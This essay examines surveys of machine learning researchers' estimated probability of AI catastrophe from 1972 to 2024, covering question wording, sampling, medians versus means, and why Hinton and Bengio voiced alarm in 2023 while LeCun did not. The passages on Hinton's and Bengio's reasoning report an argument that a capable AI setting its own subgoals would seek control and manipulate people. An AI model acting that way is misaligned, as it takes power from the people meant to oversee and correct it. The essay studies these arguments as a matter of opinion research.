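# Machine learning researchers' concern about AI catastrophe before and after 2023

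## What the surveys ask AI researchers about catastrophe

Some machine learning researchers think that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has tried to measure how many of them think so and how likely they consider it. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the survey's main question about extinction was 5% in October 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The 2024 figure comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio about results that AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

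This looks like a rise in concern, and people who accept it as one usually explain it in one of two ways. Some credit the senior researchers who warned publicly in 2023 that AI could cause catastrophe. These included several of the most eminent people in the field, and their colleagues may have followed because the arguments persuaded them or because admitting to the fear had become respectable. Many of those who gave warnings signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The Center, a non-profit organisation, said it issued the statement because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Others credit advances in the technology. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, stronger systems followed within months, and a danger that had seemed remote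 may have come to seem near.

ChatGPT's release and the public letters on AI safety both came between the survey wave that closed in August 2022 and the one that opened in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the two waves by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, mentions both in a single sentence about the year respondents had just been through. Comparing the waves therefore cannot show which event explains a change in researchers' concern without further evidence. A figure like "10%" also depends a good deal on the exact question researchers were asked.

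### Who receives the survey

AI Impacts contacts researchers who have published at leading venues, which in machine learning are mostly conferences, rather than picking experts by reputation. Through 2022 it used two of these conferences, NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). In 2023 AI Impacts added the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). One paper in the preceding year is enough to qualify, so a doctoral student with a first publication counts as much as a professor with many.

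| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| October 2023 | The 2022 authors at all six venues | 2,778 |
| December 2024 | The 2023 authors at all six venues | 1,580 |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 count excludes people AI Impacts had invited by mistake, whose replies were among the 2,052 it received, according to Portfolio.

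For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They announced the survey in advance, then sent the invitation and at least four reminders. They first tested payment by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. Of the people whose addresses worked, 15% responded.

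The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It was deliberately vague because researchers who are very worried about extinction would be keener than most to fill in a survey about it. If they answered more often than their colleagues, the results would overstate the field's concern. How well AI Impacts avoided this problem, known as non-response bias, is still in dispute.

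The choice of respondents can strongly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. The survey used a slightly modified version of ESPAI's main extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers in 2023. Part of the gap may come from the changed wording, from offering bands where ESPAI lets people type any number, or from the more than two years between the surveys. But much of it is probably because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

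### The value question

Every ESPAI respondent gets a question, here called the value question, about how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be for humanity. AI Impacts says that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone lets them. Respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five possible overall effects on humanity "in the long run". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists these as extremely good (for example, fast-growing human flourishing), good on the whole, roughly neutral, bad on the whole, and "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

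The share given to the last of these is the figure people usually cite. It is a conditional probability, the chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever arriving, and that there would be a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it did, should enter 10. If HLMI is the only way she can see AI causing such an outcome, her overall estimate of the danger is 5%. Another researcher who is certain that HLMI will arrive could also enter 10, and the survey would count the two as equally worried.

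The question gives extinction as an example ("e.g.") of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents can also count a permanent dictatorship or misery on a vast scale in that category.

### The extinction question and its three versions

Near the end of the survey AI Impacts asks about extinction more directly. Each respondent gives a probability for one of three versions of the question:

- The general version concerns the chance that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
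- The loss-of-control version has the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version repeats the general one and adds the limit "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

None of the questions tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. All of them also cover futures in which people survive but have lost all control over what happens to them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that she wanted to include futures that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some humans are still alive. She concedes that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a given answer refers to extinction and how much to the other outcomes. She suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in other risks. Headlines that report the result as a "risk of extinction" therefore claim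 more than the question supports.

AI Impacts assigns the versions at random. In 2023 about half the respondents to this question received the general version and about a quarter received each of the others. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, specialism, temperament and everything else, so any gap larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Such gaps can be large. Grace and colleagues asked half of one sample by what year HLMI would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half how likely it was to be feasible by a given year. The 50% point was about 17 years away with the first wording and about 34 with the second.

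Splitting the sample left fewer answers to each version of the question. Of the 738 respondents in the 2022 survey, only 149 answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, because AI Impacts also assigned people to different topics to keep the questionnaire short. Some critics concluded from small counts like these that most researchers had skipped the question. AI Impacts replies that in 2023 about 95% of respondents answered at least one version, and 97% answered the value question.

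The loss-of-control version of the question should not get a higher probability than the general version, because any future in which humans lose control of AI and die out is also one in which AI advances cause extinction. The reverse does not hold, since somebody could use an obedient AI to design a virus. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general version. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The reason for the gap is unclear, but naming a cause may make the outcome easier to picture.

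This inconsistency weakens one of AI Impacts' own arguments, which assumes that the group answers different versions of the question consistently. Grace reasons that a person who sees at least a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance over all time, so the field as a whole puts the general risk at 5% or more. By the same logic, the loss-of-control answers would put the general risk at 10% or more, but the researchers who got the general version put it at 5%. It is safer to track change by following one version from wave to wave. The value question allows the longest comparison, since AI Impacts has asked it since 2016.

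### Median and mean

Surveys commonly summarize hundreds of answers with a median or a mean. Suppose five researchers answer the general version with 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by the number of people, is 17.2%. Most of the gap comes from the 70% answer. If that researcher had said 20% instead, the mean would have been 7.2% and the median would still have been 5%.

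If she stays at 70% and the researcher in the middle goes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles while the mean rises only from 17.2% to 18.2%. Something similar happened in the real figures for the general version, where the median went from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024 and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Quoting only the medians therefore makes the change look much larger than quoting only the means.

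Medians can also jump because most people probably answer in round numbers, which leaves few answers between 5% and 10%. If 49% of researchers answer 10% or more, the median may be 5%, but if 51% do, it is at least 10%. It therefore helps to look at a third figure that AI Impacts reports, the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance. In the invented group of five, that share rises from two in five to three in five when the middle researcher changes her mind.

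Each respondent's five percentages on the value question add up to 100, and so do the five means in the 2023 results. The five medians add up to only 75, because the middle respondent for one outcome may not be the middle respondent for another. The median describes a typical answer and the mean gives full weight to the most fearful respondents, so neither is the field's considered judgment of the danger.

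### A changing group and a changing mind

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, in which AI Impacts puts the same questions each time to a new sample of people who published in the previous year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from a panel, in which the same experts answer each round of questions. They answered the eighth round in April and May 2026.

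The median answer in a field can change without any researcher changing their mind. In a field of 100 researchers where 60 veterans all say 5% and 40 newcomers all say 10%, the median is 5%. If 20 of the veterans stop publishing over the next two years and 20 more newcomers replace them, the median becomes 10%. Many people have entered machine learning since ChatGPT, so this could have happened in the surveys. A rise in ESPAI's figures is evidence that researchers surveyed in 2023 were more worried than those surveyed in 2022. It cannot show that any given researcher became more worried, or that a famous colleague's warning or a new chatbot was the cause.

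Panels lose members over time, and those who stay have spent months thinking about AI forecasts, which may change their views. Panels also miss newcomers to the field unless someone recruits them.

### What "concern" can mean

Concern can mean the probability a researcher assigns to a catastrophe, which both the value question and the extinction question measure, or it can mean a level of worry. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents eleven scenarios, from the spread of deepfakes to a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals wrongly, and asked whether each deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether a person who chose "extreme" thought the scenario especially likely or especially disastrous. One respondent may reasonably call extinction an extreme concern at a 1% chance, while another may choose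 the same word for deepfakes because they are certain deepfakes will spread, without thinking this would end humanity.

AI Impacts also asks for views on what people should do, including how much society should prioritise AI safety research, meaning research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". In 2023 it also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, from "much slower" to "much faster". Both questions use the present as a baseline, so answers can change even when researchers' concern does not. If governments doubled their spending on safety research, for example, a researcher who was as worried as before could go from "more" to "about the same".

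In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts showed some respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI would give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

A signature on a public statement is even harder to translate into a level of risk. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% can honestly sign it. Another who puts it at 30% may refuse because she thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, or because her employer would not like it.

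## Surveys of researchers before ChatGPT

In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Among other things, he asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and note that Michie gave almost no other details.

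The reported results of polls from the next four decades are only guesses about when machines would match people. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of the 123 people who voted thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% thought it would take more than fifty years, so neither group had much reason to worry about a takeover by machines.

Four surveys of people who publish on AI, conducted between 2012 and 2022, included the value question or a similar one. The last column below shows the probability respondents gave to the worst outcome.

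| Fielded | People contacted | Replies | Probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 (29%) | Mean 8% |
| May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | Median 5% |
| September–October 2019 | 2,652 authors at the same conferences | 524 (20%) | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| June–August 2022 | About 4,270 authors at the same conferences | 738 (17%) | Median 5%, mean 14% |

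Not all respondents reached this question. It received 373 answers in 2019, some from people who had also taken part in 2016, and 559 in 2022.

### Whom the first pollsters asked

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at the University of Oxford, polled four groups, one of which was the most-cited authors. Between November 2012 and the middle of 2013, they wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. Their question offered the same five outcomes as ESPAI's and described the worst as "existential catastrophe". Their definition of HLMI was weaker than ESPAI's, requiring only that a machine could do most human professions as well as a typical person. They reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity, including an 18% chance of the worst outcome.

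That 18% is an average over groups that disagreed. People who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a movement that wants AI research to return to its original goal of general intelligence, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 24%. Attendees at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI put it at 18%, the most-cited authors at 8%, and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body of published researchers, at 6%. Attendees of the two conferences supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so their answers largely determined the average.

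How people came to be on the list may explain this gap better than the division between "theoretical" and "technical" people that Müller and Bostrom describe. By their own account, the vast majority of those at the general-intelligence conference did technical work. Müller had organised the philosophy conference and the two men had hosted the other, so these respondents knew who was asking and had already chosen to spend several days on the larger questions about AI. The Harvard audience that gave such high estimates in 2026 had selected itself in much the same way.

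The 8% is therefore the figure to compare with later surveys of working researchers, but it comes from only 29 people. If one of them had answered 100% instead of 0%, the mean would have risen by more than three points. The invitation also revealed the subject by telling the most-cited authors that their answers would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Some people refused on principle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his attacks on AI who had been a keynote speaker at Müller's conference, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

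Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged each by personal email to reply, which brought in three more questionnaires. These three people did not expect HLMI to come especially late. Müller and Bostrom concede that three people are too few to settle anything, and the check covered only the date of HLMI, so it does not show whether the majority who never replied were less afraid.

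### From 5% to 2% and back

Katja Grace and her colleagues designed the first ESPAI wave, in 2016, to avoid both problems by sending a vague invitation to a broad group of researchers, as in later waves. As AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* explains, people learned of the extinction question only after starting the survey. About three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached that question.

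*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 10% to a bad one. The medians for the two good outcomes were 20% and 25%, so researchers generally thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

The respondents were not quite typical of the field. Grace and colleagues compared the careers of about 400 respondents with those of about 400 people who had ignored the invitation. Respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, against 11.1 for the others, and had 2,741 citations against 4,528. Grace and colleagues describe such differences as small, which seems an understatement for citations, although a few very famous researchers can raise that average a lot. If eminent researchers were much less concerned than their juniors, the survey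 would have overstated the field's concern, but the other early surveys give little sign of that. The most-cited authors' mean of 8% in 2013 is close to the mean of 7% among ordinary conference authors in 2019, though the two surveys defined HLMI differently and the older one was very small.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist who had worked on the 2016 survey, led the 2019 survey. Her team wrote to authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. A technical error left some questions out of part of the mailing, and the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Eleven percent of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, and the team wondered whether some of this was overconfidence.

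Researchers may have grown calmer between 2016 and 2019, but the evidence for that is weak. Zhang's team loosened the definition of HLMI for the new respondents, so that machines only had to collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Such machines would be less powerful and perhaps less frightening. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own because the questions were reworded.

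However, the 2019 survey had a small, rough control group. People from the 2016 survey got the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between their overall optimism and that of the newcomers. The comparison is weak because only 84 of them replied. The team also converted each person's five percentages into a single score, from −2 for certainty of catastrophe to +2 for certainty of triumph. The score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twelve, so even on this measure the shift towards optimism is doubtful. When AI Impacts returned to the 2016 wording in 2022, the median was 5% again.

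Zhang's team wrote to all 352 people from the 2016 survey, and 84 of them responded. No other survey of this period could have shown whether particular researchers had changed their minds. The team matched 49 of the 84 to their earlier answers. The date by which these 49 gave HLMI an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. For the value question, the team merged old and new respondents in every analysis, so the published results do not show whether anyone who had said 5% in 2016 still said so three years later.

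### The summer before ChatGPT

AI Impacts closed the second wave of its survey on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, so it is the last measure of the field's opinion before the events of 2023. The median was unchanged at 5%, but that figure does not show most of the survey's interesting results.

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome and that 25% gave exactly zero. The median answer, 5%, falls among the remaining respondents, who made up about 27%. Quoted alone, the median would probably give the false impression that researchers roughly agreed on a small risk.

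The answers had also spread out since 2016. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* compares individual responses from the two waves. Over six years, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%, or about 50 of 559 people, while the median chance given to such an outcome did not change. Grace and colleagues note that the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% over the same period.

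The 2022 respondents gave the two bad outcomes an average combined probability of 31%, with 17% for "on balance bad" and 14% for "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom found the same total ten years earlier in a sample made up mostly of conference-goers with a special interest in the subject, though the most-cited authors in that poll gave 21%. The surveys defined HLMI differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, ordinary machine learning authors in 2022 gave answers that in 2012 had come mainly from enthusiasts and philosophers.

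The separate extinction question gave a similar picture that year, with medians of 5% to 10% for its two versions.

Two other groups of researchers answered questions about catastrophe in 2022, and both were less worried. One was the natural language processing (NLP) community, which works on the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which ChatGPT came. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

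Three quarters of ESPAI respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Michael's lower figure. A person who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably refuse to call it plausible, and ESPAI's value question had no deadline, while Michael's covered only the period to the end of the century. Michael's question was broader in other ways. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions but left humanity to recover would count as comparable to nuclear war, though ESPAI's respondents might not have called it extremely bad "in the long run". A nuclear war started by an automated weapons system would also count, and that requires no superhuman machine. Low participation is another weakness of Michael's survey, since only 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. Even so, more than a third of the language researchers who replied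 thought a catastrophe of this size plausible, in the last year before language models made the subject famous.

In a much smaller survey in 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several kinds of expert how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The AI experts gave a median of 3%, with a margin of error from about 0.5% to 10%. The survey also included 88 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, whose median was 0.38%. Karger's question covered only literal extinction by a set date, so it should produce lower figures than ESPAI's broader questions. The experts were also a chosen group of 59 people across AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the average conference author believed.

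### Support for safety research rose first

The clearest change between 2016 and 2022 was in how much priority respondents thought society should give to AI safety research. In 2016, 5% said "much less", 6% "less", 41% "about the same", 35% "more" and 12% "much more". Different papers give the combined share for "more" and "much more" as 47%, 48% or 49%, probably because of rounding. That share had risen to 68% by the summer of 2022 and was 70% in October 2023, according to Grace and colleagues.

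Support grew by 21 points between 2016 and late 2023, and 19 of those points came before ChatGPT. The samples were modest, with 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Chance differences in who answered could produce a gap of nine or ten points between groups of that size, about half the 19-point rise.

Much of the rise may have happened even earlier. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 68% of respondents to the 2019 survey wanted AI safety to have higher priority. They warn that they had rewritten ESPAI's definition, which was about reducing risks and gave research on long-term existential risks as an example. Their version described safety research as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which hardly anyone could object to. Some of the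 jump from 47% to 68% could therefore be due to the friendlier description. But AI Impacts used its original wording again in 2022 and also got 68%, so opinion had changed by then, whether or not it had by 2019.

The two usual explanations of researchers' concern, ChatGPT and the famous warnings of 2023, cannot account for a shift that was complete, or nearly so, by August 2022. If the 2019 figure is sound, the shift came before GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers also did not come to think that powerful AI was much closer. The year by which ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022.

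A researcher could want much more safety research because of self-driving cars, for example, without fearing human extinction or having any opinion about it. The same 2019 respondents rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage a list of problems over the next ten years. The five they rated highest were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. They gave less weight than the American public did to "value alignment", the problem of making AI systems safe and faithful to human values.

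ESPAI's questions about Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may grant requests too literally are closer to catastrophic risk than its questions about safety in general. In 2016, 39% of respondents called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 30% called it unimportant or not a real problem. Respondents in 2022 rated it more important, harder to solve and more worth working on now than those in 2016 had. Answers about safety in general moved the same way over these six years, so that change is less likely to have been only about bias and car crashes.

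### Anonymous answers and public silence

Little of this concern reached the public. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. In September 2016, a few months after the first ESPAI wave closed, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity". Some AI researchers did warn the public. In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, though Russell was the only AI researcher among the four.

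The people who ran the surveys did not emphasize the extinction figures either. The abstract of the 2017 paper on ESPAI focuses on dates, such as when machines will drive trucks, write bestsellers and perform surgery. The 5% figure appears only later in the paper, as the third of four findings on the long-term future. The abstract of the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports "significant optimism" about the effect of human-level AI on society. That was a fair summary of the averages, but the abstract leaves out the extinction figures, which had a median of 2% and a mean of 7%.

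Respondents could speak freely. Müller and Bostrom promised them anonymity, Grace's team kept the 2016 answers confidential, and in 2022 AI Impacts told people on the opening page that it would publish the data without their names. Zhang and colleagues withheld individual answers altogether, because people in such a small field might recognise a colleague. In the AI Impacts survey, run in the summer of 2022, about 270 people (48% of 559) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. A researcher in that group who looked only at colleagues' public statements could easily have believed that hardly anyone agreed.

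These answers don't show that 270 people were hiding a fear. An anonymous answer takes a few seconds, and many respondents had not thought hard about the subject. In 2016 a third of them had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive. That year 63% also considered Russell's problem less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and only 8% considered it more valuable. Someone who sees a 5% chance of disaster from a machine she expects in the 2060s, and thinks today's research can do little about it, has an ordinary reason not to discuss it in public. Others may have kept quiet because they expected ridicule. The surveys before ChatGPT did not ask people why they were silent, so they cannot show how many researchers had each reason.

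## The warnings by senior researchers in 2023 and the reasons they gave

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, which many researchers had said only in anonymous surveys. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method used to train the large neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hinton and Bengio were also the two most cited computer scientists.

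Two non-profit organisations collected signatures that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

| Date | Event |
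|---|---|
| 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts closes its second survey |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the letter calling for a pause |
| 29 March 2023 | Bengio signs the pause letter |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Hinton has left Google |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement, with Hinton and Bengio among the signers |
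| 25 July 2023 | Bengio testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 12 August 2023 | Bengio publishes an essay on how he changed his mind |
| 5 October 2023 | AI Impacts opens its third survey |
| 8 October 2023 | CBS broadcasts an interview with Hinton |
| 24 October 2023 | AI Impacts closes its third survey |

The pause letter is harder to date than the other events. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he signed. The organisers had been gathering names under embargo, and somebody shared the text on social media too early, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). GPT-4 came out eight days before the first date and fifteen days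 before the second.

Hinton's public warning cannot have prompted Bengio's, because Bengio signed the letter a month before the news of Hinton's departure. The institute's staff had also consulted Bengio, Stuart Russell and others before writing the letter.

Hinton's television interview was the only one of these warnings to come after AI Impacts had opened its third survey. It aired on the fourth day of fieldwork. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said there was a chance that machines could take over. Some respondents had already replied by then, but others may have seen the broadcast before they answered.

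### What changed Hinton's mind

*'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported Hinton's departure on 1 May. Hinton, who was 75, gave his age as one reason for leaving. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that he also wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without his words reflecting on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He had once thought AI would take up to 50 years to outsmart people, but now tentatively estimated 5 to 20 years.

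Hinton had spent decades building artificial neural networks, partly to learn how the brain works, and had long assumed that they were less powerful than brains. Two days after the news broke, he told a conference that language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, and that they were beginning to do common-sense reasoning (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been impressed by PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny.

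These abilities changed Hinton's view of how such systems learn. Engineers train neural networks with backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed. Hinton helped develop the procedure in the 1980s. In a transcript published by the note-taking service Coconote, he says he had "changed my mind completely" over the previous few months and now thinks the brain probably does not use backpropagation. He gives GPT-4's performance as one reason. If he is right, a network would not need to become more like the brain to overtake it.

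Hinton's other reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. A model stores its knowledge in the strengths of its connections. Engineers can run many identical copies on different machines, train each on different data, and then combine the resulting changes to the connections, so that every copy gains what each one learned. People cannot share knowledge this way. Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics, which one person can teach another only through a long and painful process.

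He thought a cleverer system would be dangerous because someone would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, and those systems would find that gaining control helps with almost any other goal. A system much cleverer than people could gain that control by manipulating them, without operating any machinery itself.

Nick Bostrom had published a version of this last argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Russell had published another in 2019. Hinton told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". By his own account, then, what changed was his estimate of how capable AI was and how soon it would surpass people. He talked regularly with Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, but the reasons he gave were the models' performance and the advantages of digital hardware. According to the University of Toronto, he gave the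 same reasons in a talk that autumn, naming ChatGPT and PaLM. That consistency is only modest evidence that he had identified the real cause, since people who have told a story many times tend to keep telling it the same way.

### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio credited arguments and colleagues with a larger part in his change of mind. In his August essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. He understood Russell's argument that people might lose control of superhuman AI, but he still believed that AI research was broadly good for the world. He thought existential risk deserved some attention but would matter only in a distant future.

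He put it off because human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. He wrote that many of his colleagues still held these views in 2023.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. He had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning, and GPT-4 showed clear progress on these. Yet as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not changed the basic design and had probably just used more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had also been working for over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would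 arrive in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio had already given a shorter version of the same explanation in April, days after he signed the pause letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. The explanation in his August essay therefore dates from around the time he signed.

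The shorter timeline made Bengio take other dangers more seriously. Language models had learned a great deal about people and society, and a user with little technical skill could adapt a harmless model for malicious use at almost no cost. Programs such as AutoGPT had shown that a chatbot could be turned into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. Bengio began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

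The argument in Russell's book did not change the direction of Bengio's work in 2019, but much the same argument alarmed him once human-level AI seemed near. New systems seem to have made the difference, though Bengio already knew why a superhuman system might be dangerous. A researcher who had never met the argument could have been just as impressed by ChatGPT without feeling alarmed.

Hinton later influenced Bengio too. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave at Cambridge in May with explaining why human-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Bengio notes that spoken language carries about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. He had already signed the pause letter, so the talk can only have strengthened a view he already held. Because of Hinton's influence, their matching estimates of 5 to 20 years are not independent.

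Bengio found the change painful. He told TIME that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In the August essay he suggests that researchers want to see their work as good, and so look for reassuring arguments when someone tells them it may be destructive. In another essay, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. If that is true, wishful thinking would have pushed him toward worrying less. But he also has a position to defend, having announced his change of mind to the world's press, and he accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking.

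### Why LeCun was not persuaded

Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, led AI research at Meta, Facebook's parent company. He knew the same technology and had seen the same chatbots as the other two winners, but he signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement.

In public debates and interviews that year, LeCun argued that language models were a poor guide to how near human-level AI was. He said they knew little about the physical world and could not plan because they learned mostly from text, and that making them larger would not give them human-level intelligence. He also denied that an intelligent machine would want to dominate people. Humans have that drive because of evolution, he argued, whereas engineers choose a machine's objectives and can build in limits. He thought it was too early to say how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had designed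 it yet, just as nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe.

Bengio also thought that language models still lacked something, but he expected researchers to supply it within years, possibly with his own method. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the Senate that all three laureates had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence. If he described LeCun's view correctly, he and LeCun disagreed more about what progress would lead to than about whether it had sped up.

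They disagreed more deeply about control. LeCun expected engineers to work out how to control AI systems as they built them, as they had with other machines. Bengio thought that nobody knew how to control them, that companies were racing ahead anyway, and that some people would deliberately misuse them. Neither could settle the matter by experiment, because no superhuman system existed.

LeCun's employer had a commercial interest in AI, which gives some reason to discount his view, but the same objection applies to several people on the other side. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement while running companies competing to build more powerful systems.

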